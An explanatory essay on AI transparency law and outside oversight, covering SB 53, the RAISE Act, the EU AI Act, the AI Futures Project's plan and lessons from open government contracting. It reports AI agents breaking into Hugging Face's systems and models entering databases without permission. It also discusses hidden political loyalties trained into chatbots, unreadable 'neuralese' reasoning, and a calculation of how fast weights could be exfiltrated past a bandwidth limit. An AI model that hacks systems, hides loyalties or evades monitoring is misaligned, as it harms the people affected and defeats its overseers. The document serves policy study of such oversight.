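# Radical transparency and outside oversight of AI: who uses published records, and what follows

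## What is published, and what outside oversight requires

Radical transparency is the practice of publishing nearly all records by default, rather than releasing them on request or letting the holder choose which to release. For artificial intelligence (AI), it would require the companies that build AI systems, and the companies and public bodies that use them, to publish records of where the systems are used, accounts of what has gone wrong and the results of safety tests. Some advocates would publish almost all of this because they expect outsiders to catch problems that the people in charge missed or hid. Sceptics think most of it would go unread. Others would rather let a few chosen inspectors see the sensitive material in confidence.

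Third-party oversight is scrutiny by journalists, researchers, campaign groups, rival firms and independent evaluators, who neither run the activity nor regulate it. These outsiders start from a weak position because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed over a California AI bill agreed that the largest companies now do the most advanced research and rarely publish it.

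Two years later, what those companies know matters more. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), recounts that by November 2026 models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers: regulating early may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is attractive partly because it could provide evidence before anyone has to settle on stricter rules.

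### Four steps from a record to a correction

A published record leads to a correction only if someone reads it and finds the problem, and someone with power acts on that finding.

Publication can fail in plain ways: a company publishes nothing, publishes late or cuts out the part that matters. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release.)

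A failure to read the records is harder to notice. There may be too many files, they may be in a format that nobody can search, or they may not interest anyone who has time to read them. Most members of the public will never open them, so oversight depends heavily on intermediaries, the people and groups who turn raw records into findings that others can act on. The Open Contracting Partnership's *User needs*, a guide for governments that publish their contracts, begins with "Open data is a means, not an end in itself." It advises officials to start by working out who will use the data and which fields those users need.

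Even a careful and competent reader may find nothing if the published record lacks the necessary facts. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer reviewed the biological-risk tests that OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the real danger. The analyst could not tell from the tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

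Someone then has to act, and outsiders can seldom force action themselves. They need a regulator, a court, a legislature, a customer or an embarrassed board. People noticed Google's delay in publishing in 2025, but its promise to publish was a voluntary one made to the Biden White House, and some argued that the wording set no deadline, so there was no authority the critics could take their complaint to.

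A problem is corrected only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of problems would be corrected (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Where too few people read the records, publishing twice as much will hardly help. In practice the steps depend on each other, since people are more likely to read records when they have seen earlier findings lead to action. An organisation that expects its records to be read may also behave better before anyone reads them.

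### Who receives the record

Disclosure can run through three channels, and they differ in who is left to do the reading and the acting.

The readers of a public record could include a specialist no official would have thought of or an attacker looking for weaknesses, but there may be no readers at all. A report sent only to a regulator has at least one designated reader, who may also have the power to act, but outsiders cannot read it or check whether the regulator read it or did anything about it. Confidential access lets chosen inspectors ask questions and see far more than a company would ever publish. The closest such arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside an AI company. Someone still has to decide which inspectors get access and what they may say afterwards, and an inspector who finds a problem usually has to persuade someone else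 to fix it.

One way to choose between the channels is by what the record contains. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of how developers train and deploy their most capable ("frontier") models should go only to governments. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports themselves. Neither kind would go to the general public. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the scheme protects commercial secrets, but it also places heavy demands on the state. A government body fit to receive these reports would need tight security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, a combination that the paper says governments would have to develop.

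*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, instead recommended a combination of publication by companies, legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms after release. Its slogan was "trust but verify". California's legislature took up much of the scheme.

### Three kinds of record

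A deployment record lists where an AI system is used, who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Amsterdam's public algorithm register, for example, has had an entry for the software that reads number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The organisation using the system is generally the one that can write this record, but it may know little about how the underlying model works.

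An incident report is an account of a harm, a failure or a near miss. OpenAI published one after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Near misses are the hardest to collect, because there is no victim to report them. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

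An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as the multiple-choice biology questions that OpenAI gave o1-preview. Readers usually have to judge the result against the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The developer therefore tends to write the test for its own model and set the standard for judging the result.

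### What the law requires

All of this was voluntary for AI developers in the United States until California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models. The table gives the main duties. The California entries follow the statute as enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

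| Law | Document | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Everyone | Yearly review; material changes out within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model | Everyone | At or before release |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
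| SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Everyone | From January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident report | State office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Everyone | When the model goes on the market |
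| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | EU AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident report | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The public gets summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, and is told the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but has no right to the evaluations themselves. A developer may also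 black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A developer must state a model's intended uses, but nobody has to list who actually uses it, so none of this amounts to a deployment record. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law also does not cover AI systems that governments use to profile or score people.

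Incident reports are much less public than safety frameworks. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law, so journalists have no right to see them: incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from company employees. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The statute permits but does not require the office and the attorney general to pass reports on to the legislature and the governor, although CalMatters wrote that they would receive them, possibly with redactions. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information. A reader might learn from it that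 incidents of some type are rising, but not whose model was involved, which is what a customer or a rival would most want to know.

Many serious events never reach the office, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk. In the definition's first big test, the Hugging Face break-in, state officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,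 2026) reported that OpenAI had then asked the state to strengthen the law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office still opened an investigation in September. It then subpoenaed OpenAI for information about model security, as Duball reported at the start of October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 California sued, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are and that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case did not qualify for a mandatory report, but it reached court after the incident became public. This is some evidence for the value of publicity, though a break-in at another company is unusually hard to keep quiet.

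The penalties are modest. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own safety framework. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in that class. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

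Critics see the lack of any routine check as a deeper weakness. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) faults the law for producing a "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" is a little harsh, since a company can be fined for breaking its published framework, but violations are hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this point well, arguing that without systematic verification, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law thus relies on third-party oversight while withholding from third parties some of the records they would need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable, calling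 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, a larger role than any California agency has under SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the attorney general can also sue but private citizens cannot. When the governor first signed the act in December 2025, the announced penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois enacted a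 similar law in mid-2026.

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, most of the required paperwork goes to officials. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but they hand over technical documentation only when an authority asks. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of these most capable models, and they publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. Under the code, a first incident report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for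 a large company is far more than California's fines.

The American rules may change. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). It would also turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into a single national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, so the disclosure duties might outlast the state laws. A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

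### Why government contracts are a useful comparison

AI disclosure is too new to show what outsiders do with years of published records, but government purchasing has been documented long enough to show this. A government that wants a road or a batch of hospital beds plans the purchase and then issues a tender, a notice describing what it wants and how it will choose among bidders. Firms bid, officials award the contract to one of them, and both sides sign it. The work and payments follow, often with several amendments. Publishing the records of these steps so that anyone can examine them is called open contracting. The timing of publication matters a great deal, because if officials publish the terms while bidding is open, a firm can bid or object to a rigged specification. If they publish only the result, outsiders can check the price and the winner, but the contract has already been awarded.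 Readers can spot some warning signs without knowing anything about roads or beds. The best known is single bidding, where a tender draws only one offer, which investigators widely use as a sign of corruption risk. Other signs emerge only when someone links many contracts to records of who owns the firms, as the Open Contracting Partnership explains.

Government contracts are a fairly close parallel to AI records. A government, like an AI company, is powerful and knows far more about its own dealings than its critics do, and its contracts are long and technical. Some governments have published their contracts for many years, so researchers have been able to trace who read them, what they found and what anyone did about it. Slovakia, for example, has required most public contracts to be published before they take effect since 2011. The differences mostly make contracts easier to publish and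 check. Readers can compare contract prices, whereas two developers' evaluations may have almost no questions in common. A firm that lost a tender has a financial interest in whether the contest was fair. Publishing a contract for something like hospital beds is also unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, which is a risk with some AI records. If outsiders make little use of contract records even under these conditions, the prospects for AI records are probably worse. Success with contracts would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that publishing AI records would work too.

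## The case for publishing almost everything

The most ambitious current proposal for radical transparency in AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It describes what the group thinks governments should do about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at everything while being faster and cheaper. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights," so that outside groups could "check the AI company's homework."

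The group calls this part of the plan total research transparency and does not expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. The proposal is still useful here because it sets out what publishing almost everything would involve in practice.

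### How total research transparency would work

Under the plan, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and send them only to data centres that both could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox report the group's estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

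These data centres would be of two types. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers. People could send in any request, but only the model's answers could come out. Most of this use would stay private, though companies would have to log riskier work, such as designing robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics.

Research data centres would do the training and the experiments that produce new models. Companies would still own and run them, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure that the companies logged everything. The logs would feed three databases:

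- An opaque internal database would hold the model weights, the models' internal activity, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human could view it directly, including the company's own staff.
- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people physically inside the site could read it directly.
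- A public database would record whatever went into or came out of the site, including what researchers did there and what members of the public asked to see.

Anyone could request an item from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a short report. The item or report would then go into the public database. The group expects almost all algorithms to become public this way, more or less at once.

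To keep the weights from leaking out with the reports, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and allocates that bandwidth by auction. This is plenty for text, since a megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of English and a day's allowance would hold about 14 billion.

The limit does less to prevent theft. At 1 megabyte a second, or about 86 gigabytes a day, a thief with the whole connection could copy out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in 12 days. A contributor to the plan writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that smuggling out the weights over the network would take decades. For it to take 20 years, the model would have to be about 630 terabytes, or the thief would have to be restricted to a small share of the bandwidth. The group describes the limit as only one layer of defence. Since everything that leaves would also be copied to the public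 database, a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres and have the same access as a company's own researchers. They could watch a training run as it happened or run experiments on a half-trained model. This may matter more than the databases, because an outsider who doubted a published test could run a better one. For example, the analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice biology questions whether o1-preview was dangerous could have tested the model further.

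### What the public would add

The AI Futures Project's main argument is about who judges whether a model is safe. Under its plan, governments would have to decide which training methods to allow, based on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system will not cause serious harm. If the evidence stays secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Showing it to rival companies would help, since each would readily point out another's recklessness, but they all have an interest in light regulation. Publishing it would let academics and others examine it without officials having to select them. It would also let many more researchers study how to make the newest models safe.

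In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo used the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI was releasing details a few at a time, and he argued that a much richer discussion would already have been under way if everyone could have seen the whole incident. This is plausible, since outsiders were still waiting for reports from METR and Redwood Research, which were investigating it.

Publication should also make cheating harder. A company planning a forbidden training run might learn how a small team of overstretched government auditors works and evade them, but it could not predict every analysis that members of the public might run on its logs. This deterrent can work even if most of the logs go unread, as long as the company cannot tell which parts somebody will read. It fails if the company can safely assume that nobody is looking.

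A company could also train a hidden loyalty into its model. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes the political views of the company's leaders, or helps their favourite candidate. A record of every training step would give people a paper trail to follow. But training data is an obvious place to plant a hidden loyalty, and some of it would be in the opaque database, which no human can view. Investigators would have to examine that data through software, or look for the loyalty by experimenting on the model itself.

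The group also wants courts and legislatures to be able to check the regulator. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that regulators are "just a few people" who may lack expertise, fall under the industry's influence, or bully companies they dislike. With published records, outsiders could see whether a regulator had punished one company and ignored another for much the same conduct, or show that a company's complaint of persecution was baseless. Judges deciding whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally would have some way to find out how the systems were trained, which they now lack.

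The argument I find hardest for the alternatives to match concerns problems that nobody thought to ask about.

An inspector who works from a list of questions learns mainly about what the list covers. METR, for instance, had to tie each question it asked companies to a specific risk in advance, which left little room to discover anything else. Someone browsing a full record can start without a theory of what is wrong.

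Finally, publication would weaken the incentive to race, because companies gain less from rushing to find a new algorithm if rivals can copy it as soon as it appears. The group's example is "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read instead of in written words. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps safety, but each company fears that a competitor will abandon it first. If companies could see each other's research, none would need to explore neuralese just in case a competitor was doing so. A company could still benefit from being first, however, even if its lead lasted only a few months.

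The group acknowledges drawbacks, including the leak of algorithmic advances to secret projects, which it roughly guesses at two thirds of them, and the risk that companies would avoid safety research that might embarrass them. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects.

### Publishing by default instead of on request

Campaigners for open contracting were arguing against a different alternative, freedom of information laws, under which a government releases a document when somebody asks for it. The American watchdog POGO (2017) said that for most federal contracts, the person asking will probably wait weeks or months and may have to pay a fee, and that nobody else receives the copy.

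A more basic problem is that people have to know what to ask for. Before Slovakia began publishing its contracts in 2011, "someone would have to know that something wrong was going on," Gabriel Sipos, the head of Transparency International Slovakia, said in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study* (2013) of the reform. Tips came mostly from insiders, such as officials and companies that felt cheated. Authorities often refused requests, and a court appeal could take two or three years. Sipos said campaigners often did not bother.

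Once the contracts were online, more tips came from people with no inside connection. Teachers, for example, told journalists that the education ministry had bought €9,900 worth of flowers and 36 bottles of alcohol at €132 each. A campaigner in the capital would have had little reason to request those contracts. Local people also know things that are not in any file, such as which businessman is friends with the mayor.

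Publishing by default also takes decisions about disclosure away from the people with something to hide. Kenny and Karver (2012), in *Publish What You Buy*, argue for releasing whole contracts because an official who writes a summary chooses what is important and may leave out anything embarrassing. A summary also usually has too little detail for outsiders to check whether the supplier delivered what it promised. The same objection applies to California's SB 53, which gives the public a developer's summary of its risk assessments.

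Automatic publication may even save work. Some Slovak officials said it took less time than answering requests one by one, according to the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). Few contracts seem to need much protection. The Center's earlier report, *Publishing Government Contracts* (2014), notes that only 2.2% of the contracts in Australia's federal database for 2012 were flagged as having confidentiality clauses.

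AI companies would find the change much harder. A large share of their research records are commercially valuable, so they would need more exceptions. Freedom of information laws also generally give the public no right to request a private company's files, and California has exempted the incident reports that companies send to the state. For most of the records that matter, outsiders currently lack even the slow and expensive request process that Slovak campaigners complained about.

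### Deterrence

Publication might also prevent problems, because people behave better when they think somebody may read about what they have done. Kenny and Karver illustrate this with the Dabhol power plant, which an Enron-led consortium built in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The contract committed the state to buying electricity at more than twice the retail price. The plant ended up idle, and the contract ended up in court. Kenny and Karver suggest that the officials "might have paused before signing" if they had known that the terms would become public.

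If this is right, counting the problems that outsiders got corrected will understate what publication achieves. Suppose that N problems would arise under secrecy, that publication deters a share d of them, and that outsiders get a share c of the rest corrected. Then:

corrected cases = N(1 − d)c

problems prevented or corrected = N(d + (1 − d)c)

Suppose that 100 problems would occur without deterrence, and that outsiders correct 25% of the problems that do occur. If publication deters none, outsiders correct 25. If it deters 40, they correct 15 of the remaining 60. The number of corrections falls from 25 to 15, even though the total number of problems prevented or corrected rises from 25 to 55.

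A short list of corrections could also mean that nobody read the records, so advocates need evidence that officials changed their conduct. The most convincing evidence would be a change that began when officials learned that their records would be published, before anyone had been caught, and that did not occur in similar offices that kept their records secret. It would be stronger still if the offices that published first had been chosen at random. Conduct should be measured by something like an independent audit, because officials may just learn to write tidier records or move their dealings into documents that stay private. If fear of readers is the cause, the effect should be larger where readers are more likely and punishment is more severe. Hivos (2021), a Dutch development organisation, tried to isolate the effect of publication in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia by holding demand for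 the data constant.

A case from Argentina fits the pattern fairly well. In 1996 the city of Buenos Aires began publishing what hospitals paid for common medical supplies. Prices for needles and ethyl alcohol had varied by a factor of ten. After the city announced the plan, the average price fell and the variation roughly halved, the Center for Global Development reports. Deterrence would have this effect, although hospitals may also have used the figures to find cheaper suppliers. The city government was also an obvious reader of the figures, since it had its own reasons to care about what hospitals spent.

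The evidence from Slovakia is less encouraging. Most people interviewed for the Open Contracting Partnership's study thought that officials' behaviour had changed little. Peter Kunder, a data analyst at the campaign group Fair Play Alliance, said that officials who broke the rules felt safe because nobody punished them. He saw better results where a contract used money from the European Union, which could cut it off. These are the impressions of a handful of people two years after the reform, but they suggest that public scrutiny alone does little to deter officials.

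Some American campaigners make a more hopeful version of the argument about AI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. If he is right, companies should run more tests, fix more faults or delay more releases once they know the records will be published. Evidence of this would have to come from internal logs, since a company's public reports might improve while its conduct stayed the same.

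### Smaller proposals

People can want more published than the law now requires without accepting an agreement with China. Many of the more modest proposals concern models that companies use internally, because current rules mainly address systems released to outside users, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Some laws contain broad research exemptions, and it is unclear when everyday internal use stops counting as research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in April 2025 that the most advanced systems may exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. The model that led the Hugging Face break-in was in internal use at OpenAI.

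*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) proposes that companies publish facts about this hidden work, including how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks and what incidents have occurred. Particularly sensitive details would go only to the government. Companies now disclose most of this only partially and voluntarily, or not at all.

Other proposals are more conventional. Anthropic suggested in July 2025 that large developers publish their safety frameworks, which California now requires, and confirm before each release that they have implemented them. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) would have federal regulators set rules for disclosing where a model's training data came from, how the model was trained and what it can do.

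Under internal model transparency, a more unusual idea, a company that began using a new model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, and perhaps to trusted evaluators. It would not have to publish its algorithms or logs. The main aim is to slow the race to automate AI research, since a company would gain less from building a model that was brilliant at AI research if its competitors could use it too. The rule would also give access to skilled people with every reason to notice the model's faults. A regulator would only have to check that rivals were getting the same model at a reasonable price, not judge whether it was safe. The proposal's author concedes that it would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping weaker companies catch up.

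### Readers and enforcers

Slovakia's experience casts doubt on Kokotajlo's claim to Lawfare that if companies publish everything, "you sort of get that for free," meaning an ecosystem of outside organisations that judge what is safe. Transparency International Slovakia had to spend heavily to collect and clean the government's data before anyone could search it properly, and Kunder complained that the format changed every four months. Much of the journalism that followed depended on the work of two campaign groups.

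A shortage of readers would be less likely for AI records than it was in 2011. Rival companies would have the money, the expertise and a strong motive to study each other's research, even if mainly to find ideas to copy. AI systems can now read far more than any campaign group could, and the plan relies on them to search the databases. But somebody still has to decide what to look for, pay for the search and check the answer, and may have to use a model made by one of the companies under scrutiny.

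Total research transparency depends on monitoring as well as publication. The published records are only as good as the logs behind them, and American and Chinese monitors inside the data centres are needed to make sure those logs are complete. A country that adopted the publishing rules without the monitors would be trusting companies to record their own misconduct.

Enforcement is the larger gap. In the Slovak flowers case, the finance ministry audited the education ministry and found "a grave violation of the procurement rules," but recommended only that the minister avoid such problems in future. People had read the public record and an official body had confirmed the problem, yet there was no real penalty.

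In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic makes a similar complaint about the AI Futures Project's plan. The plan explains in detail how each country would see the other's research and how each could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed, but it offers almost no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Outsiders quickly notice and many are alarmed, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and they eventually agree on a ban. In this story, publication gets the problem noticed, but fixing it depends on the two leaders reaching a bargain. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but that even muddling through with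 the research visible would be a significant improvement on the present.

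## The case that published records mostly go unused

Sceptics doubt that making the research visible would bring even that much improvement. Their evidence comes mainly from older policies, such as pollution reports, food labels and schemes for villagers to monitor public services. Fox (2015) reviewed such monitoring schemes in *Social Accountability* and wrote that the belief that "sunshine is the best disinfectant" has "uneven empirical foundations." Fox had raised the same doubt in 2007, and had also asked whether accountability requires only that officials have to explain themselves, or also that somebody has the power to punish them. Publishing a record does not guarantee either condition.

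### When people use what is disclosed

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil give the fullest account of when disclosure works. They compared eighteen policies, most of them American, that make companies or public bodies publish specific facts. The three began as sceptics and ended up calling themselves pragmatists. They found that people use new information if they can understand it, think it will help them get something they want, and can fit it into the way they already make decisions.

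Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles have worked well. Diners see an A, B or C in the window just when they are deciding whether to go in. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals worked less well. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of what was in them. Many workers also couldn't easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

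Fung and colleagues assessed eight policies in detail and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. This is a better record than the sceptics' slogans suggest. But these policies published a few chosen facts in a standard format, while radical transparency means publishing nearly everything and leaving readers to find what matters. A hygiene grade, for example, is closer to the official summaries that campaigners for full publication distrust.

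Advocates can reply that they need only a few expert readers, not millions of diners. American mortgage disclosure, one of the three highly effective policies, supports them. Banks had to report their home loans by race, gender and income. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators used them too when deciding whether to let banks merge, and banks tended to improve their lending before applying. A few readers were enough here, but one of them was a regulator that had to decide whether to approve mergers the banks wanted.

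### Why a record goes unused

Reading takes time, and most of the benefit of catching a flaw goes to other people. Someone who reads a record only for what a correction would bring them will read it if:

p × q × b > c

Here p is the chance of finding a flaw, q is the chance that reporting it gets it corrected, b is what the correction is worth to the reader personally, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose a city of 500,000 people overpays for a road by €500,000, so that correcting the error is worth €1 to each resident. If a resident has a 10% chance of spotting the overcharge and a 14% chance of getting it corrected, the expected reward for an evening spent reading the contract is 1.4 cents.

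A firm that lost a tender has far more to gain from reading the records than most people do, and a newspaper gets a story even if nobody corrects the problem. Records without such readers will probably go unused. In some places, requesting records is also dangerous. Fox cites Indian media reports that at least 50 people had been murdered after requesting information under the country's right-to-information law.

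Published records may lack the data a willing reader needs. Mandelbaum's *From transparency to data use* (2017) points out that an analyst checking for collusion needs the names of all the bidders and the amounts they bid, including the losing bids. Mandelbaum's organisation, Development Gateway, ran more than a million Ukrainian procurements through its software. The software flagged about 10,000 because the winning bid was far below the others, and in 2,000 of those the winner had also bid just under the government's own estimate. The other firms may have bid only to make the contest look real. Nobody could have found this pattern in a database that listed only winners and prices. A system card that gave a model's final score on a dangerous task, but not the number of attempts, would be similarly incomplete.

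Other records contain everything relevant, but their readers cannot judge them. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object to the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, especially for algorithms. *Transparent to whom*, another paper from the same period, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience". Both arguments apply with some force to AI models, since a person could have every number in a model and still not know how it will behave.

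Readers may also lack a standard to compare the record with. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to look for tools other than disclosure when experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk, or when nobody can communicate it clearly. Restaurant inspectors have an agreed checklist, but AI developers largely choose their own tests, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a good result only means that the test was easy.

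Finally, a reader may find a real problem and get no response. In one experiment that Fox discusses, researchers and an Indian education group told parents in Uttar Pradesh how their children's schools were doing and how to take part in running the schools. This did not increase parents' involvement with the public schools. The official channel was a village committee of the head teacher, the elected village head and three parents whom local officials had picked, and 92% of villagers did not know it existed. Many people took the experiment as proof that citizen oversight fails. Fox objects, fairly I think, that hardly any oversight took place, so the experiment could not test whether it works.

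An experiment on road building in Indonesia is harder to interpret. Asking villagers to monitor the work did little to stop money going missing, while the promise of a central government audit reduced the missing share from 24% to 16%. But the audits rarely led to official penalties, and local officials mainly feared the reaction when auditors' findings were read out in the village. Publication therefore mattered, but villagers received a professional's finding about their own road rather than raw records.

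Fox calls the public's ability to make demands "voice" and the state's capacity to respond to them "teeth". After rereading 25 quantitative evaluations, Fox concludes that schemes offering information alone have mixed results and that those combining voice with teeth are more promising. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Fox sorted the studies after their results were known and the successful schemes often changed several things at once. In Uganda, schools closer to newspaper outlets received more of the grants due to them after the papers published the amounts. But the government was also sharply raising enrolment and school spending at the time, so parents had other reasons to pay attention.

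### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a government publishes 1,000 records that each contain a flaw. Outsiders read 10% of them closely, recognise half of the flaws in those, and get 14% of the recognised flaws corrected:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.14 = 7

The other 993 flaws remain. The table shows what would happen if the government or its critics improved one step at a time.

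| Change | Records read | Flaws recognised | Flaws corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 7 |
| Outsiders read every record | 1,000 | 500 | 70 |
| Readers recognise every flaw in what they read | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Officials correct every recognised flaw | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Outsiders read every record, but officials can investigate only 50 findings | 1,000 | 500 | 7 |

Doubling any one of the three rates doubles the number of corrections, so it makes sense to improve whichever is easiest to double. The reading rate has the most room to grow because it starts at 10%. This is a problem for the sceptics, since it suggests that a large supply of inexpensive readers could multiply corrections by ten.

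The last row shows how they could still be right. The 14% figure may hold only while findings arrive slowly. If the responsible office can investigate only 50 findings a year, sending it 500 won't increase that number, and the money would be better spent on investigators.

### AI as a reader

AI has made reading records by far the cheapest step to improve. Software can go through millions of records that no newspaper could afford to examine, including scanned and badly formatted ones that campaigners previously couldn't analyse. Development Gateway says its tool lets users summarise thousands of long contracts in hours. In 2025, the Open Contracting Partnership described a system in Kazakhstan that scans government purchases every day for 43 warning signs, using a language model to extract facts from PDF files.

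People still don't use AI procurement tools mainly to check up on governments. The Open Contracting Partnership's July 2026 round-up, *AI in public procurement*, ranks oversight third of four uses by maturity, behind cleaning data and automating paperwork.

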